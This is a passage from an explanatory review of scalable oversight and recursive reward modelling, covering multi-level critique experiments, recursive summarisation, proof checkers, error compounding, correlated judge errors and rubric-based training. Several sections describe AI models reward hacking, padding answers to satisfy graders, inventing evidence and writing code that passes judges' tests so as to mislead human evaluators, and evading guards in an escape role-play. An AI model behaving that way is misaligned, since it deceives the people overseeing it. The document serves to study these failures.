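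An experiment that compares assisted people only with unassisted people can't detect whether they are deferring to the model, because deferring to a good model also raises accuracy. A better comparison is with people who see the model's answer and its supporting argument. In July 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten this baseline with human judges and a leading model. Jain and colleagues' result comes close, since people who saw only the evidence judged the uncertain sentences better than people who saw the verdict and the confidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests that, before relying on an assistant, developers could measure whether it beats the unaided judge and whether the judge verifies its claims.

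None of these researchers trained an agent on the assisted judgements. They measured how well judges evaluated a fixed set of answers, but an agent in training keeps changing its answers and may learn to make mistakes that both the judge and the assistant miss.

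## Does the recursion hold over several levels, or do mistakes grow?

The argument by induction works only if errors stay bounded from one level to the next, and experiments with a single assistant can't test that. A few research groups have run experiments with several levels, either of judging or of work. None followed the 2018 procedure exactly, so it matters how close each came.

### Critiques of critiques

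Writing a critique takes effort, so if judging is generally easier than producing, judging a critique should be easier than writing one. Judging that judgement should be easier still. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this with 32 university graduates and sets of 64 multiple-choice questions, mostly from Chinese exams. The procedure had up to four stages:

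1. Two people each answered a question and explained their reasoning.
2. A critic read the question and both answers, said what was right or wrong with them, and gave an answer of their own.
3. A second-level critic read the question, both answers and two critiques, and then answered the question too.
4. On some tasks, a third-level critic read all of this plus two second-level critiques, and gave a final answer.

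One reading question asked which option did not show the value of traditional crafts. The passage mentioned pottery for everyday living, while one option mentioned pottery for medicine. A reader has to compare four options with the whole passage to find this mismatch, but a critic who sees it in someone else's answer can check it in seconds.

In a second set of tests, language models wrote the answers and the lower-level critiques, and people judged only the last stage. The table shows how often people chose the right answer, in percent:

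| Task | Own answer | Critique | Second-level critique | Third-level critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, judging people | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 93.8 |
| English reading, judging people | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 67.2 |
| Harder maths, judging Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Harder maths, judging Qwen2.5-72B | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| Harder English, judging Qwen2.5-7B | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
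| Harder English, judging Qwen2.5-72B | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

When people judged people, accuracy rose at every level, including on three further tasks that stopped at the second level. But a third-level verdict takes more work, seven pieces in all: two answers, two critiques, two second-level critiques and the final judgement. Wen and colleagues therefore compared other ways to use the same effort. On school maths, a majority vote among seven plain answers was right 85.9% of the time. Two answers followed by a vote among five critiques reached 88.3%. Two answers, two critiques and a vote among three second-level critiques reached 91.2%.

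Stacking did clearly better than collecting more plain answers, but the third level beat a vote at the second by only 2.6 percentage points, which is fewer than two questions out of 64. On English reading, the third level was about four points ahead of the best vote. Results for the second level, at five pieces of work, were also mixed. It beat the best vote by four points in school maths and by less than two in three other tasks, and tied with it in Chinese reading.

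### Easier judging or more information

Wen and colleagues conclude that critiques are easier to judge than to write, and that this remains true at higher levels. Another explanation for their results is that later judges know more, because they have read several people's attempts and can add their own.

A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose a critic accepts any answer that both people gave, and otherwise ignores them and solves the problem alone. On school maths, people solved 66.3% of the problems. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over three wrong options, two people agree on the right answer 43.9% of the time and on a wrong one 3.8% of the time. They disagree in the other 52.3% of cases, and the critic then gets 66.3% of those right. The critic's accuracy is

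0.439 + 0.523 × 0.663 = 0.786

or about 79%, without judging anyone's reasoning. The real critics scored 82.5%. Real mistakes are probably not independent, since some problems are hard for everyone, so the strategy would do somewhat worse in practice and the critics' reading of the reasoning may have contributed more than the gap suggests.

Some of the evidence does suggest that judging gets easier at higher levels. Third-level critics scored 93.8% on school maths, whereas simply counting the six earlier answers as votes would have scored 87.5%. People also spent less time on second-level critiques than on answers in four of the five tasks, even though they had more to read. On Chinese reading, the time fell from 17.8 minutes to 10.3. Wen and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to compare two attempts than to assess one, and that earlier critiques show them where to look.

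In the voting comparisons, nobody read the answers that went into the vote. A cleaner test would give one judge six answers to read, and another judge two answers, two critiques and two second-level critiques. Both would read the same number of attempts, and only the levels of critique would differ.

The distinction matters because recursive reward modelling is for tasks that people can't do. If the gains come from pooling attempts by people who each solve two thirds of the problems, they should shrink as the tasks get harder and people's attempts become useless. If critiques are easier to judge, the gains could persist on harder tasks.

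*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) considers a chain of judges in which each one sees only what the previous judge passed on, and proves that later judges never have more detailed information than earlier ones. Wen and colleagues avoided this restriction by showing every critic the original question and all the earlier work. The proof also concerns only information, and a judge who has all the information needed can still miss the important sentence. An extra level can therefore help by pointing out something in the material that the judge overlooked or by adding something new, such as the result of running a program, but another verdict on the same text without reasons does neither.

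### When a model did the work

The tests with Qwen2.5 are closer to the intended use, because the models outperformed the participants on these questions. The larger model answered 63.3% of the harder maths questions correctly, compared with 43.8% for the participants. After reading its answers, people reached 68.8%, which is higher than they would have scored by always accepting one of its answers.

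Higher levels added little. The third level scored below the second in three of the four tests, by one, two and three questions out of 64, and above it in the fourth, by five. Chance could explain all of these differences. On harder maths with the larger model, people at the third level got just one more question right than the model's own second-level critiques did. The experiment doesn't show that a third level hurts, but it also doesn't show the steady improvement that people showed when they judged each other.

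Wen and colleagues also had small language models do all the judging. In most cases, critiques and higher-level critiques were little or no better than the models' first answers. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy did rise a little on maths problems that it often got wrong, from 31.7% to 34.6%, 35.2% and then 35.9% with each further level of critique.

When one of two second-level critiques was right and the other wrong, the third-level critic gave the right answer 51% of the time with Gemma2-9B and 52% with Qwen2.5-14B. When both were wrong, it was right less than 3% of the time. These models are weak by current standards, and stronger ones may be better at choosing between two critiques. But if both critiques make the same mistake, the next critic has no disagreement to investigate, which is a problem for strong models too.

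As in the tests of single assistants, nobody trained an agent on these judgements.

### Summaries of summaries

An older OpenAI project, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), did train a model over several levels. It trained GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels, that averaged over 100,000 words. A program cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. At each level, people compared pairs of summaries, and the model was trained on their choices through ordinary reward modelling.

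People judged each summary only against the text the model had received, so they never had to read the whole book. Wu and colleagues estimate that each judgement would have cost over 50 times as much if it had come from someone who had read the book.

They say their method counts as a form of recursive reward modelling if the purpose of the lower-level summaries is to help people evaluate the higher-level ones. The summaries do serve that purpose. But they are also all that the model sees when it writes the next summary, so the method splits up the work itself. In the 2018 procedure, the agent would read the whole book and write the whole summary, and the assistants' summaries would only help the user judge it. (GPT-3 could take in only about 1,500 words at a time, so it couldn't have read a novel in one go.)

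This difference affects how mistakes spread. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. Any later summary that repeats the proposal is faithful to its input, so a rater who follows the instructions has no reason to give it a lower score.

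Wu and colleagues paid two people to read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rate the whole-book summaries. The best model's summaries received 6 out of 7 a little over 5% of the time and 5 out of 7 a little over 15% of the time. On average they were much worse than summaries written by people. Ratings for whole books were also significantly lower than those for any single step, which Wu and colleagues attributed to errors accumulating from level to level.

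More training at higher levels didn't fix this. A model trained only on each book's first group of passages, and on the summary that combined them, did about as well as one trained on every level. The last model trained on every level was noticeably worse than the one before it. The researchers suspect that the higher levels were hard to train on because errors compounded and because the summaries the model saw in training differed from the ones it later wrote itself. Extra training on the lowest level did usually improve the ratings one level up.

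### A proof checker with its own checker

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, came closer to the 2018 procedure. At the Chinese company DeepSeek, they trained a language model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which software can't verify automatically. The system has three roles:

- The *prover* writes proofs.
- The *checker* reads a proof, lists its problems and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. This score is the prover's reward.
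- The *auditor* (the researchers call it a meta-verifier) reads the checker's report and scores whether the problems are real and justify the checker's score.

Mathematicians first scored a sample of proofs, and reinforcement learning rewarded the checker for matching their scores. The checker could still earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the correct low score for an invented reason. Mathematicians therefore scored a sample of the checker's reports as well, and the auditor learned from those scores. Training then multiplied the checker's reward by the auditor's score. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the checker's scores for proofs stayed just as accurate. However, the auditor measured this quality, so part of the rise may come from the checker learning to write reports that the auditor scores highly.

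As the prover improved, mistakes in its proofs became harder to find. The researchers then showed the human experts several of the checker's reports on each proof before asking them to score it. This is almost exactly the central step of recursive reward modelling, in which an assistant that learned from people's judgements helps them judge a more capable agent. The researchers used the experts' scores to train a better checker, and used that checker to train a better prover.

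In the last two rounds, an automatic procedure replaced the human experts. The checker wrote several independent reports on each proof. When a report found a problem, the auditor assessed that report several times, and it counted only if most assessments confirmed it. If enough confirmed reports gave the same lowest score, the proof received that score. If no report found a genuine problem, the proof received full marks. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. They report that the automatic scores agreed well with expert judgement.

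With a large amount of computation per problem, the finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians checked the final proofs, so these results don't depend on the system's own grading. Any mistakes the checker and the auditor made didn't grow enough over these rounds to ruin the prover.

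The system differs from the 2018 procedure in three ways. The auditor supplied part of the checker's reward directly instead of helping a person judge the checker. People no longer took part in the scoring towards the end. And the experts could judge the proofs without help from the start, so the assistance mainly saved them time. That last difference also makes the result convincing, because nobody could have confirmed it otherwise.

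More recent work doesn't necessarily come closer to testing several levels. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weaker model's critiques help train a stronger model. The method keeps a critique only if it is relevant and the stronger model answers correctly after reading it. This requires questions with known answers, and it involves one critic rather than a chain. None of these projects had people judge a series of agents, using each one to help judge the next.

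### A simple model of growing errors

Whether errors accumulate or fade is the question that Leike and colleagues left open in 2018. A toy model with invented numbers shows what the answer depends on. Let e(k) be the share of judgements at level k that are wrong, and suppose that

e(k) = a × e(k−1) + b

Here b is the share of new errors at each level, which would occur even with a perfect assistant. The number a says how strongly the errors of one level affect the next. If a is 0.5, an assistant that is wrong 10% of the time adds 5 percentage points to the errors one level up. Set b to 0.02 and start with no inherited errors, so that level 1 has an error rate of 2%:

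| | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | 2% | 3.5% | 3.9% | 4% |
| a = 1 | 2% | 6% | 10% | 20% |
| a = 1.2 | 2% | 7.3% | 14.9% | 52% |

When a is below 1, the error levels off at b / (1 − a), which is 4% for a = 0.5. When a is 1 or more, the error keeps growing. For a = 1.2, it passes 100% at level 14, where this model of the error no longer applies. Over the three to five levels that Leike had in mind, the difference between the two cases is noticeable but not dramatic.

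An a above 1 means mistakes grow. Suppose an assistant overlooks a type of false citation that is rare at first. If the agent in training learns that these citations earn high scores, it will produce more of them, and the user will misjudge more outcomes than would be expected from the assistant's original error rate.

Among other simplifications, the model treats all errors as equally serious and keeps *a* and *b* constant, although harder tasks would probably raise both. Nobody seems to have measured *a* for recursive reward modelling. The results on school maths, where the error fell from 33.7% to 17.5%, 9.4% and 6.3%, don't provide an estimate, because the critics at every level judged the same question and each level had another chance to correct the one before. In recursive reward modelling, each new level brings a more capable agent and a harder task.

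A stack that makes some errors can still be useful. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that training labels built from the answers to smaller questions only need to contain fewer errors than the model's direct answers. Similarly, if a user alone would misjudge 40% of outcomes, a five-level stack that misjudges 15% is an improvement.

### Checks that go back to the work itself

Leike and colleagues suggest dampening errors by using several agents together and by training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. People can also judge a sample of outcomes directly and correct any mistakes they find.

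In the worst case in the table, where a = 1.2, a check at every level that removes half of all errors reduces a to 0.6 and b to 0.01, and the error settles at 2.5%. If the check happens only at every third level, the error settles at about 27% just after each check and is higher in between. With a check at every fourth level, the existing error slightly more than doubles between checks and new errors add to it, so removing half isn't enough and the error grows without limit.

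John von Neumann worked out how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts, and *Cognitive Cells* (2026) applies his idea to chains of language models. If each of ten steps fails 2% of the time and any failure ruins the result, the chain fails about 18% of the time. Extra steps that restore the correct result can keep the error bounded however long the chain is, provided each restoring step makes fewer errors than have built up since the last one. The paper recommends concentrating checks on the early steps, because later steps depend on them. The book summaries seem to fit this advice, since extra training helped more at the bottom level than at the top.

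In recursive reward modelling, a fresh check would mean reading some of the novels in full or rerunning some of the experiments. Just rereading the assistant's report provides no new information. Such checks are easiest at the low levels, where the user can still judge the work alone. They take more work at higher levels and eventually become impossible.

### Why shared mistakes defeat voting

Using several assistants instead of one sounds like a cheap alternative to human checks. How well this works depends on whether the assistants make the same mistakes. Suppose three assistants each misjudge 10% of outcomes. They might all vote on the same question, or they might each assess a different aspect, such as plot, grammar and characters, so that a single mistake spoils the overall judgement. The share of wrong judgements is then:

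| | Mistakes on the same outcomes | Independent mistakes | Mistakes on different outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three | 10% | 2.8% | 0% |
| One mistake spoils the judgement | 10% | 27% | 30% |

The bottom row follows a result in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, which shows that the combined error lies between the largest single error and the sum of all the errors. Shared mistakes are an advantage when assistants divide up the judging, because they affect fewer outcomes than separate mistakes would. But voting can't correct them, because every assistant makes the same mistake.

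Language models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This happened substantially more often with more accurate models, and with models that had the same developer or underlying architecture. So the votes of the assistants a developer would most like to use may add the least.

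Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how much information is lost. Among ten language models acting as judges, the average correlation between the errors of any two was 0.21, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. They calculate that the ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula gives the same figure, with n for the number of judges and r for the correlation:

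n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

As n grows, the result approaches 1/r, so even a thousand judges with this correlation would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

Mixing models from different companies doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested how well nine judges from seven model families could tell whether one sentence follows from another. The panel never did meaningfully better than its best single member, and more sophisticated vote weighting recovered at most 11% of the missing accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of automated judge. The language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors, so passing difficult cases from one kind of judge to the other helped little.

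A vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

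Repeating a check with the same model helps only if the model can sometimes notice the flaw. In its most intensive mode, DeepSeekMath-V2 keeps revising a proof until it passes 64 checks or runs out of attempts. If each check had an independent 10% chance of noticing a certain flaw, all 64 would miss it only about 0.1% of the time, but if the model doesn't understand that type of flaw at all, every check will miss it. The model's scores on competition problems suggest that such blind spots were rare in that kind of mathematics, but they provide little evidence about other subjects.

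Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure each judge's accuracy and identify the mistakes that judges share. Someone still has to establish the right answers for those examples, so voting doesn't fully replace fresh checks.

### How many steps to take

A developer who wants to supervise a much stronger model can do it in a few large steps or many small ones. Each small step is safer, but more steps give more chances for failure. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) worked out the best number of steps for *nested scalable oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then counts as trusted and oversees the next. They include recursive reward modelling among the methods that work towards this kind of oversight.

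They treat each step as a game between a *guard* and a stronger opponent that tries to get past it. Each model has an Elo score as a guard and another as an opponent. If the guard's score is G and the opponent's is H, then

P(guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal scores give 50%, and a guard that is 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. The theory also makes these assumptions:

- A model's score in the game rises in a straight line with its general ability. Engels and colleagues allow for a floor, where a model is too weak to play, and a ceiling, where extra ability no longer helps, but leave these out of their final estimates.
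- The steps are equally large in terms of general ability.
- Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose the final model is 800 points above the first guard in general ability, each point of general ability adds one point to a model's game score in either role, and a guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. A single step then succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps succeed 25% of the time and four steps 33%, which is the best result. With ten steps the chance falls back to 23%, because the risks of many fairly safe steps add up.

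Dividing an increase in capability into several steps of oversight helps only when overseeing an equally capable model is easier than evading oversight. Otherwise, one step is best. This condition is similar to the assumption that judging work is easier than producing it, but it has to hold even when the model is trying to evade oversight.

Engels and colleagues estimated the scores from four games between language models: a debate, a party game about spotting a liar, a search for hidden flaws in code, and a role-play about an AI system trying to escape. With a 400-point gap in general ability and the best number of steps, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game, 10.0% for code and 9.4% for the role-play. The rates were lower for larger gaps. In the code game, extra ability helped opponents more than guards, so two steps were best for a medium gap and one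 step for a large gap. In the other three games, the best number of steps grew with the gap.

The result for debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who picks a side at random succeeds half the time, whereas random play in the other games almost never succeeds.

The percentages aren't predictions for recursive reward modelling. The researchers played only single steps and calculated the rest. They told models to act as opponents instead of training them to, and no model learned anything from being overseen. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and their 14 models spanned only 274 points. A 400-point gap is larger than any they tested, so the estimates assume the straight lines continue.

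The estimates also treat the steps as independent and every failure as final. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on each other, which could make errors grow or shrink. In the invented example with four steps, each step succeeds 76% of the time. If the developers noticed every failure and could repeat each failed step once, with the same chance of success, the overall chance would rise from 33% to 79%. But when an opponent gets past the guard, the guard has missed it, so the developers would need another way to detect the failure.

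## What happens to the flaws that the judges miss?

A flaw that no judge notices doesn't lower the agent's reward. If it also saves effort or makes the outcome look better, training will reinforce it and the agent will produce it more often. Missing a flaw does less damage in a one-off review, where nobody adjusts the work to suit the reviewer.

### Leaving out an aspect

The judging has to cover every aspect that matters, and a simple example shows why. Suppose an agent has 48 hours of computing time to produce a research paper, and that clarity, novelty and correctness all matter. Its quality in each is the square root of the hours it spends on it, so returns diminish, and the paper's true value is the sum of the three. The user and the assistants score only clarity and novelty. The agent starts out spending most of its time on correctness, and training gradually shifts the hours:

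| Hours on clarity, novelty and correctness | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 and 40 | 4.0 | 10.3 |
| 16, 16 and 16 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| 22, 22 and 4 | 9.4 | 11.4 |
| 24, 24 and 0 | 9.8 | 9.8 |

Training helps at first, because the agent had been neglecting clarity and novelty. The paper's true value peaks when the hours are equal, but the score keeps rising. The final paper is worse than the one the agent wrote before training, even though it scores higher.

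*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version. In the paper's model, s is the state of the world, U(s) is its true value to the user, and C(s) ≤ 0 is the limit on resources. U and C both rise with every attribute the user cares about, so the user wants more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The reward depends on only some of these attributes.

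Their first result is that if the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the reward ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the agent could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one.

The second result concerns how bad this can get. Pick any value u, however low. Optimising the incomplete reward will sooner or later bring the user down to u or below, under two conditions:

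- For every u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is closed and bounded. Roughly, going far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad for the user.
- An omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The second condition fails in the example, since the agent can't spend less than zero hours on correctness. It would hold if the agent could gain clarity by inventing ever more results, because a fraudulent paper can be far worse than no paper.

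The theorem assumes a fixed reward and optimisation that never stops. It also assumes that the reward contains no information about the omitted attributes, but a reviewer checking for novelty might notice a wrong result. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) builds on a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom about workers who shift effort away from tasks that are hard to measure. It proves that an agent with limited effort puts too little into unmeasured aspects even if it gives them some weight, rather than ignoring them. If the agent in the example gave correctness half the weight of the other two aspects, it would spend about 5 hours on it instead of 16.

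Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to make the agent leave all the omitted attributes unchanged, which is difficult when nobody has a full list of them. The other is to update the reward regularly, so it always covers the attributes where an improvement would currently be worth most. In the example, the user would start by scoring clarity and novelty, and would stop or change the scoring once the agent spent 16 hours on each aspect. Updating the reward is guaranteed to help only if the agent wastes no resources and changes things slowly compared with how often the user updates the reward. The user also has to know the state of the omitted attributes at each update.

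### Searching for gaps in the judging

Leike and colleagues would remedy this by having agent 2 propose how to divide up the judging and agent 1 look for gaps. For the research paper, agent 1 would point out that nobody is checking correctness, and the problem would be solved once the user agreed.

This case is easy because every user knows that correctness matters. Suppose instead that the paper's test data had leaked into its training data, which makes a model look better than it is. A user who has never heard of this problem may reject the suggestion to check for it, and agent 1 then learns not to make such suggestions. Agent 1 may also overlook a gap without any sign of the omission.

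Leike and colleagues also mention judging a division by its results in the real world. That could reveal an omission nobody had thought of, but only after it had caused trouble.

*RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method close to the first remedy. The method uses an adversarial process to find and repair defects in lists of scoring criteria before reinforcement learning starts. Such lists are now a common way to divide up judging, so they also provide evidence of how often people and models leave something out.

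### What written criteria miss

A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria for one task. A language model grades an answer by marking each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns. Suppose the rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for naming the likely cause, 3 for advising the patient to see a doctor, and 2 for listing a drug's side effects. An answer that does only the first two gets a reward of 8/10. Developers use rubrics to train models on open-ended work in areas such as medicine and science, where no program can check the answer.

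Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish failures where the grader misapplies the rubric from failures where the rubric omits something that matters. They trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions, once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models from different companies then compared each trained version's answers with the original model's.

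Even with the strong grader, the results on medical questions depended on whether the panel used the rubric. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but reduced factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

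This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular format. Less than 9% rewarded being correct or avoiding something undesirable. It is fairly easy to list what a good answer should mention, but very hard to list all the ways an answer could be misleading, bloated or subtly false. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more incorrect ones.

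Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations. They trained each version only once. All the judges were language models, so the result could partly reflect a preference among them for shorter answers. The fall in conciseness is large enough that human readers would probably notice it too.

An aspect of an answer can also suffer when the rubric includes it but gives it little weight. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, sorted the criteria for chatbot answers into five broad aspects, such as factual reliability and communication style. Each question's rubric covered two to five of them. During training, the total score kept rising while the score for conciseness fell, as the model listed redundant material that might satisfy another criterion.

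Xia and colleagues tried having answers compete separately on each aspect, with equal weight for all the aspects that a rubric covers. They compared this with *rubric dropout*, which ignores a random selection of criteria at each step so that the model can't rely on any of them. (*Rubric Dropout* (2026) introduced that method after finding that exploitation sets in late in training.) The table gives average test scores over the last third of training:

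| Test | Before training | Ordinary rubric | Best version of dropout | Equal weight per aspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 61.8 | 67.4 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 36.4 | 40.7 | 45.0 | 49.7 |
| Medicine | 34.6 | 53.8 | 55.5 | 55.7 |

Even the ordinary rubric improved the model on these tests, so an incomplete rubric doesn't always do net harm. Equal weighting helped least in medicine, where the rubrics were already the most balanced.

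Equal weighting can't help with an aspect that the rubric leaves out. To cover such aspects, Xia and colleagues added the score of a general reward model, trained on people's overall preferences, after removing the part of that score that the rubric's aspects already explained. They report that this worked better than using either signal alone or simply adding the two. A score based on overall preferences can reflect problems that nobody wrote into the rubric, but it also brings back the biases of overall impressions.

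### What human critiques add

Like DeepSeek's proof checker, a judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. Some reward models now write a critique of two answers before choosing one, but developers usually train them only on whether they choose correctly, and a guess is right half the time. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the models' critiques with those of human annotators. When the models chose the right answer, their critiques were flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small specialised model.

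In one example, a model chose the better of two answers about the French Revolution but described both as factually correct. The human critique pointed out historical errors in the worse answer. A reward model trained only on which answer is better receives full credit for such a judgment, even though it missed the errors.

Wang and colleagues therefore gave an extra reward when a critique made the same main points as the human one, and models trained this way chose more accurately than models trained on verdicts alone. The human critiques seem to provide information that another model can't easily replace. In a small test of 49 critiques, GPT-5-mini correctly judged whether a critique was sound 49% of the time when it judged directly, and 86% of the time when it compared the critique with a human one. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 73% and 92%.

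Human critiques are expensive, so Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used them for only 12,000 of their 60,000 training examples. A second model learned from these critiques to list the points that a good critique should cover, and to mark each one as correct, missing or wrong in the reward model's critique. The trained reward models improved on seven benchmarks. The second model resembles the agent that looks for omissions, except that it learns what to look for from people. If the annotators consistently overlook a type of flaw, the second model has no human example of that flaw to learn from.

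These rewards also have to discourage padding. Wang and colleagues found that rewarding a critique only for how many of the human points it included tended to cause reward hacking, so their measure also counts how many of the critique's points match human ones.

### How a blind spot becomes a habit

Even when somebody judges every aspect, the judge will make mistakes. Suppose that half of an agent's answers are good, 49% have an obvious flaw, and 1% have a hidden flaw and sound very confident. The judge rejects all the answers with obvious flaws, but approves all those with hidden flaws and 90% of the good ones, rejecting the other 10% for sounding hesitant. In each round of training, the share of each kind of answer grows or shrinks in proportion to its approval rate.

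| Training rounds | Good answers | Answers with a hidden flaw | Judge's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 46% |
| 1 | 98% | 2% | 90% |
| 20 | 86% | 14% | 91% |
| 40 | 42% | 58% | 96% |
| 60 | 8% | 92% | 99% |

The judge was wrong about only 6% of the original answers. Training first removes the obvious flaws, which greatly improves the answers, and then slowly replaces good answers with convincing bad ones. Researchers call this second phase *overoptimisation*. Real training is less orderly, and an agent can also discover flaws that its original answers didn't have.

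Leike and colleagues reproduce an early example from Ibarz and colleagues' 2018 experiments with Atari games. Ibarz's team trained a reward model on human feedback, froze it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The reward model's score for the agent kept rising while the actual game score collapsed. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the effect using a second, "gold" reward model in place of the user. According to *RubricArmor*, they found that optimising the first reward model beyond a certain point lowered the score from the second.

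The rubric experiments show the same pattern in newer models. Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the trained model had newly learned to satisfy, according to its grader, and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. A better judge therefore reduced the problem substantially, although the panel still rejected some of the model's apparent gains.

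It can be hard to tell a loophole from a good idea. Leike and colleagues mention move 37 in a game played by the Go program AlphaGo. No human would have recommended the move, but it turned the game in the program's favour. A judge who punished everything surprising would prevent some reward hacking but lose much of the benefit of training on outcomes.

Exploiting a mistaken reward is different from *reward tampering*, where the agent interferes with the feedback, code or memory that determines its reward. Tampering calls for secure software and hardware, because better judging doesn't prevent it.

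### Learning to convince people

An agent that fools a reward model may still produce work that people recognise as bad. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people would be fooled too. (This is a different group from the one that tested critiques of critiques.) They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They then asked people to judge 250 answers from each model before and after training. The 35 people who judged the answers about passages had three minutes for each, and the 10 students who judged the programs had ten minutes.

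For the passages, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on careful human judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they first watched how people checked code. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward went to any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. The last two columns show how often people approved answers that were wrong:

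| Task and reward | Rise in overall approval | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific judgements | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models' answers were hardly more correct. The people who judged programs didn't get careless, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests.

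The trained model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and tended to pass the judges' own tests, even though the model had never seen them. In one case, its program passed 26.8% of the official tests but all of the judge's. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the judge's first one.

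Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general. A model could produce these results without intending to deceive anyone.

The exact percentages may not apply to current systems or to careful experts, because the models had only about 7 billion parameters and were weak even for 2024, and the time limits probably made people easier to fool. The direction of the effect is more likely to hold, since it appeared in all three experiments and with ordinary rewards.

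Such flaws may also be hard to detect from the model's internal activations. Wen and colleagues tried a *probe*, a small classifier that reads these activations. An earlier probe had almost perfectly detected bad code from a model deliberately trained to sabotage its work, but the method did little better than chance on the programs discussed here. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) warns that a result like this may mean only that the probe failed to transfer to a new task, while the model still represents the flaw in some other way.

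The same paper treats invented citations as an unusually clear case of the underlying problem. Someone has to look up the sources to tell whether an answer is well sourced or only looks that way, and people who give feedback often skip this step because it takes time.

### What an assistant changes

An assistant can do checks that people skip, such as looking up every citation or running thirty difficult tests on a program instead of two easy ones. How much this helps in training depends more on whether the assistant always misses the same flaws than on how many it finds.

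In the example with hidden flaws, the flawed answers spread because the judge approved them more often than good answers (100% against 90%). Suppose an assistant exposes a random 20% of the hidden flaws each time and raises no false alarms. The judge then approves only 80% of the flawed answers, which is less than the rate for good answers, so the hidden flaws die out.

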